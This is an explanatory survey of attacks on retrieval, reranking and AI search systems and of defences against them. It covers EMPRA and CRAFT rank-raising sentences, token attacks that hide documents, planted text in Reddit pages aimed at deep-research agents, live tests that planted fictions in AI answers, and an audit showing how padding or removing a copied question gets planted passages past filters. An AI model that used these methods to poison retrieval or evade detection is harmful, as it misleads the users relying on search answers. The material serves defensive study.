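Text that resembles part of a reranker's prompt can also affect a passage's score. Tamber and Lin cite a 2024 study by Andrew Parry and colleagues, which found that adding "relevant" or "true" to a passage could manipulate the rankings of rerankers whose prompts contain words such as "Relevant".

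### A classifier and a stricter prompt

Tamber and Lin trained two small classifiers to recognise altered passages. They trained both on passages with copied queries and keywords. They also trained one on passages with added sentences from random web text, and the other on passages with added sentences from hateful text.

The classifier trained on random sentences missed at most 2.2% of each kind of attack on six of the seven test sets. On the seventh, a collection of COVID research, it missed 8.9% of random sentences and 12.7% of hateful ones. The other classifier missed between 12.2% and 26.3% of random sentences. Tamber and Lin conclude that detection remains difficult, though the first classifier's results look fairly good. But the test attacks were constructed the same way as its training examples, and an attacker could use a different method.

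Even a low false-positive rate produces many false positives in a large collection. The better classifier flagged 1.2% of MS MARCO, or about 106,000 passages. The one trained on hateful sentences flagged 12.6% of a collection of financial posts, possibly because the posts contain coarse language.

GPT-4o gave fewer 3s to passages with added text under a stricter prompt. The prompt instructed it to give a 0 to passages with harmful, irrelevant content and never to give a 3 to passages with unrelated content. On the 2019 queries, the share of passages that received a 3 fell from 42.5% to 9.8% for those with random sentences and from 24.0% to 0.9% for those with hateful sentences. These figures are averages over different positions and amounts of added text.

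The stricter prompt also made GPT-4o agree less with human graders. Its average error rose from 0.56 to 0.64 points on the 2019 queries and from 0.46 to 0.56 on the 2020 ones. A search company that used this judge to compare two systems would be better protected from attacks, but its measurements would be less accurate.

### EMPRA: moving a sentence towards the query

A query copied into a document is easy to spot, so *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) tries to get the same effect with a fluent sentence. The attacker wants to promote an existing document and can see how the target reranker orders results, but not its weights or scores.

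The attack starts with a sentence from the document and an anchor, which may be the query, the top-ranked document or a sentence from that document. It then moves the sentence's vector e towards the anchor's vector a in small steps:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \eta\,\operatorname{clip}\big(\nabla_e \cos(e_t, a),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\big)$$

The clip function limits how far the gradient can move each number. With the study's settings, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, no number changes by more than 0.001 per step, or 0.025 over 25 steps. This limit is meant to keep some of the original sentence's meaning.

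After each step, a second program turns the vector back into text. It generates a candidate sentence, embeds it and revises it to bring its vector closer to the intended one. This produces one new sentence for each pair of original sentence and anchor, and the attacker tries each new sentence at every position in the document. The attacker keeps the version with the best average of two scores, which measure how naturally the sentences follow each other and relevance to the query.

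The relevance score comes from a helper model, which can be a public model or one the attacker has trained to imitate the target reranker. To train it, the attacker sends queries to the reranker and records the order of the results.

For each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries, Bigdeli and colleagues attacked ten documents, five ranked between 51 and 100 and five ranked between 996 and 1,000. The target was a small reranker based on MiniLM. The table shows how many of these documents reached the top ten.

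| Attack | From places 51–100 | From places 996–1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| EMPRA, helper trained on 6,837 queries to the target | 95.6% | 64.9% |
| EMPRA, helper trained on 200 queries to the target | 83.1% | 47.5% |
| EMPRA, four public helpers | 74.3–85.2% | 35.1–47.6% |
| Query copied to the start | 86.9% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 asked to rewrite the document | 65.0% | 28.7% |

Bigdeli and colleagues present EMPRA as independent of any imitation of the target, but its headline figure of 96% depends on the helper model that best imitates the target. With every other helper model, EMPRA put fewer documents in the top ten than copying the query did, by up to about 13 percentage points. Its advantage in those cases is that the added text is harder to filter.

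As in the 2020 attack on document retrieval, every altered document was already on the reranker's list, so the results don't show that EMPRA could get a document past the first stage.

Some of the promoted documents had arguably become more relevant. One query was whether anyone can take prenatal vitamins, and the document ranked 91st didn't answer it. EMPRA added a claim that anyone can take them during pregnancy, and the document rose to first. IDEM, an older attack in which a language model writes a linking sentence, added a claim that children can't take them, and the document rose to second. The reranker ranked the document higher when it contained an answer, without checking whether the answer was true.

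The altered documents also worked on two other rerankers. With the best helper, 92.2% of documents originally ranked 51 to 100 reached the top ten on an ELECTRA-based reranker, and 89.6% on a DistilRoBERTa-based one. HotFlip passages, by contrast, rarely transferred between retrievers. All three rerankers were trained on MS MARCO, which may have helped the altered documents transfer. A fluent sentence about the query also depends less on one model's quirks than a string of odd tokens does.

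The evidence that people wouldn't notice the changes is weaker. Two annotators reviewed 32 documents for each attack and judged that 59% of EMPRA's documents looked unmanipulated. They said the same of only 50% of the originals, so they may have been guessing. A program that checks whether text is acceptable English flagged 28% of EMPRA's documents and 22% of the originals, which makes it nearly useless as a filter.

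### CRAFT: training a model to write the sentence

EMPRA has to search again for every document. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, propose CRAFT, which trains a language model to write rank-raising sentences directly. The training has three stages:

1. A language model reads the query, the target document and the top-ranked documents, and writes candidate sentences. The attacker inserts each one at different positions and records the document's new rank. If none works well enough, the language model revises the best candidates and tries again.
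2. The attacker trains a language model to reproduce the successful sentences.
3. The trained model writes several sentences for the same document. The attacker pairs the best one that reaches the top k with the best one that just misses, and trains the model to prefer the first.

The last stage uses direct preference optimisation. If s⁺ is the successful sentence, s⁻ the unsuccessful one and x the query and documents, the paper gives the loss for each pair as

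$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi(s^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(s^- \mid x)]\big)$$

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to a sentence, β controls how strongly the preference counts, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With β = 1, the loss is 0.41 if the model assigns the successful sentence twice the probability of the other, and 0.22 if it assigns four times the probability. Pairing a success with a near miss gives the model more to learn from than pairing it with an obvious failure.

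CRAFT rejects training sentences that repeat or answer the query, so a rise in rank is harder to defend as a real gain in relevance than the vitamin document's rise was. Bigdeli and colleagues report that CRAFT outperformed earlier attacks on three sets of MS MARCO queries and transferred between joint rerankers, embedding models and rankers built on large language models. Mixing types of model may therefore offer limited protection.

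They say that the attacker no longer needs the target after training, but their procedure for attacking a new document still inserts several candidates, scores each version with a ranking model and keeps the best. An attacker without access to the target would need a substitute for this step, and EMPRA's results show how much a poor substitute can weaken the attack.

### Making a document disappear

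An attacker may also want to hide a document, such as a Wikipedia article that contradicts a false claim. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who can add ten tokens to the end of a document but doesn't know the retriever, the rest of the collection or what people will ask.

A language model first writes several queries that the document could answer. The attacker then uses another model, g, as a substitute for the unknown retriever and looks for an altered document d′ that solves

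$$\min_{d'} \max_{X} \operatorname{sim}\big(g(d'), g(X)\big)$$

where X is any text on the document's topic. The search alternates between two moves. It changes the ten added tokens to lower the document's similarity to the closest sample query, then changes the queries to bring them closer to the document again. Targeting the closest query matters because lowering only the average could leave one query that still finds the document. The search chooses tokens in much the same way as HotFlip.

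The attack worked better when it compared the substitute model's vectors for individual words instead of its final embeddings. Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that optimising a distance in a model's last layer has less influence, once carried back to the input text, than optimising one in the first layer.

They attacked every relevant document in four collections of 50,000 to 62,000 documents each. The average share of relevant documents in the top 50 fell from 44.2% to 37.5% with a retriever based on Qwen1.5, the worst affected of seven. It fell only from 33.3% to 32.9% with the smallest Qwen3 model. The other five retrievers lost between 1.1 and 4.2 percentage points.

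These effects are modest for an attack meant to hide documents. Even with Qwen1.5, the number of relevant documents in the top 50 fell by only about 15%. The likely reason is that similarity on the target model rarely fell by much. In a check of the theory, when the attack lowered a document's similarity to a query on the substitute model, the similarity also fell on the target in 58.9% to 80.0% of cases, depending on the collection, but it fell by 0.05 or more in only 0.9% to 7.6%. A small drop removes a document from the results only if the document was already near the cut-off.

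The main comparison was with three other attacks rather than with ten random tokens, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the optimisation. However, altering all the relevant documents at once may have understated the danger to a single document, because a document altered alone would have to compete with unaltered relevant ones.

The same method was far less useful for raising a document's rank. When Li, Cao and colleagues reversed it to push an unrelated economics document into the top 50, recall rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%.

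A reranker can't undo a demotion that pushes a document off the candidate list, because it never receives that document. Li, Cao and colleagues tested two retriever-reranker pairs on lists of 25, 50 and 100 candidates. The final ranking got worse in 23 of the 24 comparisons, usually slightly. Passing more candidates to the reranker would include documents that had slipped only a few places, but it would also let in more planted passages.

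Filters that examine only retrieved passages also miss altered documents that were not retrieved. A filter could check the whole collection instead, but ten strange tokens are hard to detect in a long document. The attack raised the perplexity of every document it altered, yet between 88.6% and 97.3% of them still had lower perplexity than the text with the 100th-highest perplexity in the original collection.

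## Tests on live AI search products

Researchers tested most of the attacks described so far on fixed collections, where they could insert a passage and look up its rank. AI search products search the open web, which changes daily, and their owners don't publish how the products rank results. To study these products, some researchers alter search results inside a test program, so that nothing false goes online, while others publish a harmless fiction and wait to see whether the products repeat it.

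### A simulated attack on research agents

Deep-research agents are programs that split a question into many web searches and write a cited report from the results. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech simulated an attacker who adds a sentence to a page that these agents often retrieve, such as a Reddit thread. They ran 176 questions on 11 subjects through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google's search results and wrote their reports with the small model GPT-4o-mini.

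Depending on the agent, between 16.7% and 23.4% of the retrieved pages came from sites where users write the content. More than half of those pages were on Reddit. The agents also repeatedly retrieved the same pages for different wordings of a question, so an attacker doesn't have to predict how people will phrase it. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 wordings of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

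Zhang and colleagues placed a program between the agent and the search engine to avoid posting anything online. When a search returned the chosen page, the program added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the page's snippet, which was typically about 25 words long. When no search returned the page, the agent received the ordinary results. The table shows how often the final report mentioned the invented name.

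| Agent and number of altered pages | Runs that retrieved an altered page | Mentions, among those runs | Mentions, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM, one page | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM, three pages | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| STORM, one page | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM, three pages | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink, one page | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink, three pages | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |

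According to the paper's detailed results, when agents had retrieved the altered page, 38% to 51% of their reports mentioned the invented name. Across all runs, the share was 22% to 37%. The abstract describes the higher range as the share of reports in which agents cited the planted text.

Altering three pages instead of one raised the overall rate by 9 to 11 percentage points. For STORM and OmniThink, the rate rose mostly because the systems retrieved an altered page more often. Altering every retrieved page from one Reddit forum raised STORM's overall rate further, to 51.4%, but OmniThink's was 20.0%, slightly lower than its rate with a single altered page.

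OmniThink is the agent that relies most directly on embeddings. It cuts the retrieved text into pieces and, for each section of the report, keeps the three with the highest cosine similarity. Zhang and colleagues attribute OmniThink's lower mention rates to this step, but they didn't test the agent without the step or optimise the planted words against its embedding model. GASLITE's triggers show how much such optimisation can help an attacker, so OmniThink might do worse against one who used it.

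The simulation favoured the attacker in several ways. Zhang and colleagues chose the pages from records of each agent's searches, which an outsider wouldn't have. Their program always put the planted words in the snippet, whereas a real search engine might show a different part of the page. The simulation also had no moderators who could delete the text.

A second experiment dropped the assumption about snippets and gave the agents whole Reddit threads, each with about 130 planted words at the end. Those words made up less than 4% of the retrieved text. With three altered pages, the invented name still appeared in 30% to 53% of reports when altered pages were retrieved, and in 18% to 31% of all reports.

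Results varied widely by subject. When agents had retrieved an altered page, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a language model is less likely to accept an unknown currency. For weight-loss supplements, no agent retrieved an altered page. In a larger test of 460 questions about supplements with little evidence behind them, Co-STORM retrieved planted text for 99 questions and mentioned a nonexistent compound in 46 reports (10%).

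Zhang and colleagues counted the sources that two AI search products cited for the same 176 questions, but they didn't attack any commercial product because that would have meant publishing the text. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (3 of 748) in OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's product may therefore be harder to attack through Reddit, although the count misses pages that a product retrieves but doesn't cite.

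### A hot dog contest and a deodorant

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked him as the best hot dog eater among technology journalists, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. In a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said he had received a tip that a blog post could be enough to change the answers AI tools give other people.

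The page took 20 minutes to write. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating its claim within a day. Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat it, which could mean that the model treated the page as unreliable or that Claude's search never returned it.

The topic had little competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that search interest in it was a flat line. Almost any ranking method, whether it compared embeddings or matched keywords, might therefore have put Germain's page first.

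In a test closer to ordinary advertising, the marketer Deana Burke invented a deodorant brand, Morrowen, and promoted it with a three-page website and one article on the newsletter service Substack. It-daily's *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf* reports that three weeks later, ChatGPT put Morrowen first in all four answers to narrow questions about skin irritation from baking soda and magnesium. ChatGPT never mentioned the brand in answer to 13 broader questions, such as which deodorant is best.

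ChatGPT also left Morrowen out when Burke turned web search off, so the recommendation came from retrieved pages, not the model's training. The reports disagree about other products. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) says other language models recommended the brand too, while it-daily says Claude and Gemini never did.

Burke's results on 17 questions suggest that success depends on how many other pages answer the question. But her pages may also have matched the narrow questions more closely. A retriever would then rank them higher even if many other pages answered those questions.

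### Posts about a made-up concept

A larger live test at Fudan University, reported in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), began by finding out which websites AI search products cite. The researchers put 120 questions to ten products and recorded 17,211 citations. Twenty websites supplied 70.8% of the citations in Baidu's Wenxin, where citations were most concentrated, and 20.5% in DeepSeek, where they were least concentrated. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing sites linked to the cited pages. On 15 of these sites, new users could do both without serious obstacles.

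They published articles on three topics, each on nine sites that the products often cited. The first topic was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented method for controlling fuel in spacecraft. The second was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and the third was an invented keyboard. Every article contained made-up names or figures so the researchers could recognise its content in an answer. They then asked each product five questions per topic every day for a week.

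| Topic | Products that cited an article | Answers citing an article, after the first citation | Answers repeating an invented detail, after the first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Debate about programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The percentages look high partly because they leave out products that never cited an article and the days before each product's first citation. Across all three topics, all ten products and the whole week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated an invented detail. Nearly 40% of answers about the concept cited an article, compared with about 9% for the keyboard and about 5% for the debate.

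A product could also cite an article without using its claims. Perplexity cited articles about the concept in 13 of 35 answers but repeated none of the invented details.

The debate was the only one of the three topics that many others had written about, and it had the lowest citation rate. The keyboard result is harder to explain, since no other page described that keyboard. The questions asked which keyboard would suit someone and whether to buy it, so pages about real keyboards may have competed, much as real deodorants may have in Burke's broader questions. Liu and colleagues say they can't isolate the cause, because the topics differed in novelty, competition and the kind of question.

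They repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop and a television programme, and published three posts about each. For nine of the ten topics, at least one product cited the posts. The exception was a scented storage box, apparently because the products misread its name. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post. The results confirm that the method works for names nobody else has used, but they add no evidence about topics with established sources.

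The researchers took all the main test's articles off the web after 11 days, but several products continued to cite them during the next four days.

Companies already sell this kind of publicity. The researchers paid one of them $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the company had published 13 posts on five sites, and within another hour ByteDance's Doubao had cited one of the posts and repeated the invented terms. A single purchase is little evidence of how often such services succeed.

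### Scarce sources and established websites

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of website mattered. They wrote pairs of similar articles about five obscure travel destinations and put one article from each pair on a site that the products often cited. In every pair, that article appeared in an answer before the other. On one rarely cited site, no product cited or repeated a post until there were 20. After a week, no product had cited any of the 40 posts on the researchers' own WordPress site.

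That result seems to conflict with Germain's, since his page was also on his own website and succeeded within a day. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 stories on topics with little or no information on the web, known as data voids, and published one page about each story. One story claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They put the pages on three kinds of website and asked three products about them 25 days later.

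| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Perplexity's Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website more than six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New website, submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New website, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table shows how often an answer cited the page, used its content or listed it as a source, which happened in 31% of 504 answers overall. Every story filled a gap, but the pages on unsubmitted new websites still failed every time, so a lack of competing pages was not enough. Germain's site may have succeeded where the Fudan researchers' WordPress site failed because search engines had already indexed it, though neither Germain nor the researchers checked this.

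Being in Google's index doesn't explain the whole difference either. Within 48 hours, Google had indexed the pages on both the old website and the submitted new websites, but Gemini was more than five times as likely to use the old website's pages. The comparison isn't exact, because the old and new websites carried different stories.

The style of the pages seemed to matter much less. Most included features that earlier research had linked to citations, such as statistics, references and a summary near the top, but ten pages had none of them. The two groups' success rates did not differ detectably, but ten pages are too few to rule out a modest effect.

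Of the 149 answers that cited or used a page, only 26.8% included a warning or expressed doubt, even though the evidence was thin. The share was 41% for questions that sounded sceptical and 16% for neutral ones.

These results don't show how much easier it is to plant a claim in a data void than on a well-covered topic. Guerra and colleagues explain that success varied widely even among their invented stories, so a fair comparison would have to keep the topic the same and change only the amount of competition. That comparison could be unethical, since it might involve publishing false claims about a subject such as vaccines. They attached one absurd story to heavily covered news, the Epstein files, and it succeeded in 11.1% of answers, but one story is too few to support a conclusion.

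### Did embeddings have anything to do with it?

A product could repeat any of these fictions without comparing embeddings. The search engine first has to return the page, which may depend on keywords, links, freshness and the website's reputation. The product then selects which results to pass to the language model, and may use embeddings or a reranker. Finally, the sources can differ in how much they influence the model's answer. An outsider can observe only the answer and its citations.

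The live tests offer more evidence about the first stage than the second. The website's age and how it reached the index strongly affected the results, and neither changes the embedding of a page's text. Having few competing pages helps at every stage, because a page with no rivals can rank first under almost any formula, and the model has no other page that could contradict it.

Guerra and colleagues' comparison of writing styles doesn't rule out a role for embeddings. All their pages contained the unusual terms that appeared in the questions, so the embeddings of pages with and without statistics were probably about equally close to the question's. Researchers could measure the effect of embeddings by publishing two pages about the same invented topic on the same website and optimising only one to be close to likely questions, but none of these live tests did this.

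Laboratory success rates such as PoisonedRAG's poorly predict how often an attack will work on live products, where a search engine first has to find the planted page. Live tests measure the risk to users more realistically, but researchers can't tell from them which part of the product needs fixing.

### How companies and moderators responded

Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the owners of all ten products. According to the paper, the owners of Doubao, Qwen, Kimi, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI acknowledged the report and indicated that they would consider its recommendations in future work. Those recommendations included drawing on a wider range of websites and watching for sudden clusters of new posts. The paper doesn't describe any specific changes made in response.

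After an early version of the Cornell Tech study became public, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements said that people were already planting recommendations in the forums to influence AI answers, and they changed their moderation practices.

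## Detecting planted passages, and an audit of the detectors

Some question-answering systems remove suspicious retrieved passages before the language model reads them. Such a filter can miss a planted passage or remove a genuine one. Papers on these filters often report very few misses, but *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) argues that many of those results depend on features of the test passages that an attacker could easily remove.

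### Perplexity and uneven halves

The simplest filter removes text that a language model finds improbable. For a passage R of |R| words, the filter computes

$$f(R) = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_i \log p(r_i \mid r_0, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

where p is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the words before it. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, f is about 3.0 and the perplexity is 20.

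Song and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that such filters catch garbled text much more easily than fluent text. PoisonedRAG's black-box passages are fluent. Kumar and Sahaym set a GPT-2 filter to remove about 1% of genuine search results, and it missed all of these passages on Natural Questions.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, propose a filter called RAGuard that looks for passages with uneven halves. Their reasoning is that planted text is less coherent, so its perplexity varies more from one part to another. RAGuard retrieves more passages than the language model needs, splits each in two and removes any passage that fails one of three tests:

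- The difference between the two halves' values of f is among the lowest or highest 2.5% for a sample of passages.
- The larger of the two values is among the highest 2.5%.
- The passage's similarity to the question is among the highest 2.5%.

Suppose one half has f = 6.5 and the other has f = 3.0. The average of 4.75 may look ordinary, but the difference of 3.5 probably doesn't. If both halves have f = 6.5, the difference is zero and only the second test can catch the passage.

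The similarity test depends heavily on the choice of sample. Cheng and colleagues describe sampling at random from the collection. But in a collection of 2.7 million passages, the top 2.5% for any question contains about 67,000, including every passage the retriever is likely to return. If the test compares all of them with the same question, it would remove nearly all the results. Kumar and Sahaym's version avoids this by setting the cut-offs from genuine search results.

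Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard was highly effective against six attacks, two of which they designed to evade it. They also prove a lower bound on the share of target questions that the system answers correctly:

$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - e^{-ck}, \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x\right)^2 x$$

Here k is the number of passages the model reads, and x is the probability that a passage is planted and gets past the filter. The guarantee is very weak, because with five passages the guaranteed accuracy never exceeds about 3%. It also falls to zero as x does, but answers should become more accurate when fewer planted passages get through, so the printed formula may contain a mistake.

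### Groups of similar passages

PoisonedRAG plants five passages that make the same false claim, so their embeddings are close together. Two defences from 2025 look for such groups. TrustRAG, by Huichi Zhou and colleagues, begins by sorting the results into clusters with k-means and removing passages that are too alike. RAGDefender, by Kim, Lee and Koo, uses clusters and shared words to estimate how many results are planted, then removes that many passages, choosing those closest to one another.

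Kumar and Sahaym ran the published code for TrustRAG and RAGDefender on PoisonedRAG's passages, mixing five planted passages with five genuine ones for each of 100 questions. TrustRAG's first stage removed 99.6% of the planted passages and 12.2% of the genuine ones. RAGDefender removed 88.4% of the planted passages and 5.2% of the genuine ones.

The results were less useful when the filters received only the top five passages, of which an average of 4.79 were planted. TrustRAG then removed all five passages for 84 of the 100 questions, which prevents the false answer but leaves the language model with nothing to answer from.

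Genuine passages on the same subject can also resemble each other. In a collection of financial documents, Kumar and Sahaym's own version of TrustRAG's first stage missed 0.9% of planted passages but removed 66.5% of genuine ones.

### Contradictions between passages

A filter can also look for contradictions between passages. ReliabilityRAG (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to detect pairs of passages that contradict each other. It links every such pair, then keeps the largest set of passages with no links between them.

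Suppose seven genuine passages place a town in one county and three planted passages place it in another. The largest set without contradictions contains the seven genuine passages. If the attacker plants eight passages instead of three, the largest set contains the planted ones, and the filter removes the genuine passages.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested ReliabilityRAG with ten passages per question. With three planted passages and Llama 2 writing the answers, ReliabilityRAG cut the attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 74% to 18%. With five, the rate fell only from 77% to 48%. With GPT-4o and five planted passages, the attack succeeded more often with the defence (46%) than without it (30%).

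Kumar and Sahaym's version of the contradiction filter did even worse. On Natural Questions, it missed 93.5% of planted passages and removed 45.8% of genuine ones. The published method also uses signals of each document's reliability, so this result may understate how well the whole system works.

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) checks the answer instead of the passages. It records a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, just before the model starts to answer. A small network then compares them with labelled activations from correct and manipulated answers. The paper reports that this method detects 98% of manipulated answers, with a false-positive rate close to 1%.

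This method needs access to the model's internals and examples of successful attacks. The manipulated examples come from planted passages and the correct ones from accurate passages, so the network may have learned to recognise the style of planted text rather than the model's response to a falsehood.

### A question at the start of every passage

Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used planted passages containing a copy of the target question, which PoisonedRAG's published code puts at the start of every planted passage. Five others used planted passages with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repeated text. Two used passages with neither, and the remaining six were not described in enough detail to tell. In one evaluation, every genuine passage had 100 words, while the planted ones had 119 to 162. A detector that only counted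 words had an AUROC of 0.999 there.

To measure how much the question helps filters, Kumar and Sahaym deleted it from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. They evaluated the filters on 40 questions, using a collection of 24,295 documents. The retriever still returned 93% of the planted passages in its top ten, down from 99%. The table shows what each filter missed and what it wrongly removed.

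| Filter | Planted passages missed, with question | Planted passages missed, without question | Genuine passages removed, with question | Genuine passages removed, without question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Contradiction | 93.5% | 86.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
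| Search for the question's exact words | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. Its similarity test probably explains much of the drop, since a passage that repeats the question has a vector unusually close to the question's. TrustRAG and RAGDefender had smaller drops because the five planted passages still resembled one another.

The last row is a crude rule that no one proposes as a defence. When the planted passages included the question, it caught all of them and removed only 2.5% of genuine passages. A filter can therefore do very well on PoisonedRAG's standard passages by detecting only the copied question.

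Deleting the question does weaken the attack. When Kumar and Sahaym ranked the passages with Contriever against the five best genuine results from the full collection, the average number of planted passages in the top five fell from 4.79 to 2.40, or 48% of the places, as in Zou and colleagues' own test.

Even so, deleting the question would probably help an attacker against RAGuard. In the small collection, about 19% of planted passages that included the question got through both the retriever and the filter, compared with about 71% of those without it. If the retriever returned only 48% of the shorter passages and RAGuard missed 76.3% of those, about 37% would still reach the language model. The 37% is a rough estimate because it combines results from two different tests.

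### A good AUROC with a useless threshold

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks planted passages as more suspicious than genuine ones. A filter also needs a threshold, the score above which it removes a passage, and even when the ranking is nearly perfect, that threshold can let planted passages through or remove genuine ones.

In a constructed example, four genuine passages have suspicion scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and three planted ones have scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes exactly the planted passages. The attacker then rewrites them, and their scores fall to 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Each planted passage still scores higher than every genuine one, so the AUROC is still 1, but the filter now misses all three.

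Kumar and Sahaym got nearly this result with their own detector, a small neural network that estimates the probability that a passage is planted. In a collection of medical abstracts, the planted passages were much shorter than the genuine ones, and the detector caught them all. When they padded the planted passages to normal length with shuffled words from genuine abstracts, the AUROC was still 0.953, but the detector missed 98.6% of the passages at its usual threshold. The share of planted passages reaching the language model rose from 0% to 94%.

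The detector had learned to score short passages as suspicious, so padding a passage lowered its score. A lower threshold, set for a false-positive rate of 5%, would have reduced the share of padded passages it missed from 98.6% to 32.1%. But an owner who has never seen the padded passages has no obvious reason to lower the threshold.

A different type of model, a set of decision trees, avoided this failure using the same information. It caught every padded passage and failed only after Kumar and Sahaym also removed the copied question, which lowered its AUROC to 0.571, close to guessing.

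Shuffled words raise a text's perplexity, so a real attacker would be unwise to use them. Padding with ordinary medical prose is more realistic, and more of the filters had trouble detecting it. The table shows the share of planted medical passages that each filter missed.

| Filter | No padding | Shuffled words | Ordinary medical prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.2% | 0.0% | 36.1% |
| RAGuard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51.9% |
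| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 82.7% | 78.1% |
| RAGDefender | 0.0% | 15.1% | 40.5% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's detector | 0.0% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

Kumar and Sahaym give less weight to the perplexity and RAGuard results in the last column. Fluent padding changes a passage's average perplexity as well as its length, so it is a poor test of whether length caused the failure. The cause doesn't matter to an attacker, though, and the retriever still returned 84% of the passages padded with prose.

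The perplexity filter also ranked passages well but had a poorly placed threshold. With prose padding, its AUROC was 0.981, yet it missed 36.1% of planted passages. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, it would have missed only 9.2%.

Kumar and Sahaym also tested their detector against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker copied the style of genuine passages, then replaced words until the result evaded the detector, with up to 500 attempts per passage. Of the retrieved passages, 97.7% evaded it. The same passages raised RAGuard's miss rate from 16.2% to 89.7%, although the attacker hadn't tuned them to RAGuard. TrustRAG's first stage missed only 6.9%, but it removed 48.7% of the genuine passages.

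### What false positives cost

Twelve of the 21 evaluations in the audit did not report a false-positive rate at the threshold the filter used. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether a filter recognises planted passages or just removes a lot of text.

Even a rate of 5% affects many ordinary questions. Suppose a search returns ten genuine passages and the filter makes its mistakes independently. It removes half a passage per question on average, and the chance that it removes at least one is

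$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

So two questions in five lose some genuine evidence. This often does little harm, because another passage contains the same fact. But when only one of the ten passages contains the answer, the filter removes that passage one time in twenty.

The independence assumption is doubtful for filters that remove groups of similar passages. At the same 5% rate, such a filter would affect fewer questions but remove more evidence from each.

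Most questions in a real system are probably not under attack, which makes false positives more important. If each question retrieves ten passages and an attacker plants five of them for one question in 1,000, then 9,995 of the 10,000 retrieved passages are genuine. A filter that catches all five planted passages but has a 5% false-positive rate also removes about 500 genuine ones, so only about 1% of what it removes is planted.

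Several filters in the audit removed more than 5% of genuine passages. Across the four collections, Kumar and Sahaym measured average false-positive rates of 9.8% for RAGuard, 24.4% for TrustRAG's first stage and 42.0% for the contradiction filter. At these rates, the filters would remove about one, two and four of every ten genuine passages, respectively. RAGuard can replace some of the passages it removes because it retrieves extra ones at the start.

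### How reliable is the audit?

The audit is a preprint, and its experiments are small. They cover four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, with 40 test questions per collection and a single retriever. The thresholds for the perplexity filter and RAGuard come from at most 200 genuine passages, so a few unusual passages could noticeably change the results.

Kumar and Sahaym also wrote their own versions of seven defences. They ran the original code for only two of these, TrustRAG and RAGDefender, and the results broadly agreed with those from their own versions. RAGuard's fall from 0.953 to 0.758 was not checked this way, so it could reflect an error in their version. An earlier draft of the audit reported that another defence blocked most genuine text, but the researchers later traced this to a mistake in their own version.

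In three of the four collections, the planted passages were generated from templates, which may make them easier to detect than text from the original attacks. The perplexity filter missed only 6.2% of the templated medical passages but all of PoisonedRAG's own passages on Natural Questions.

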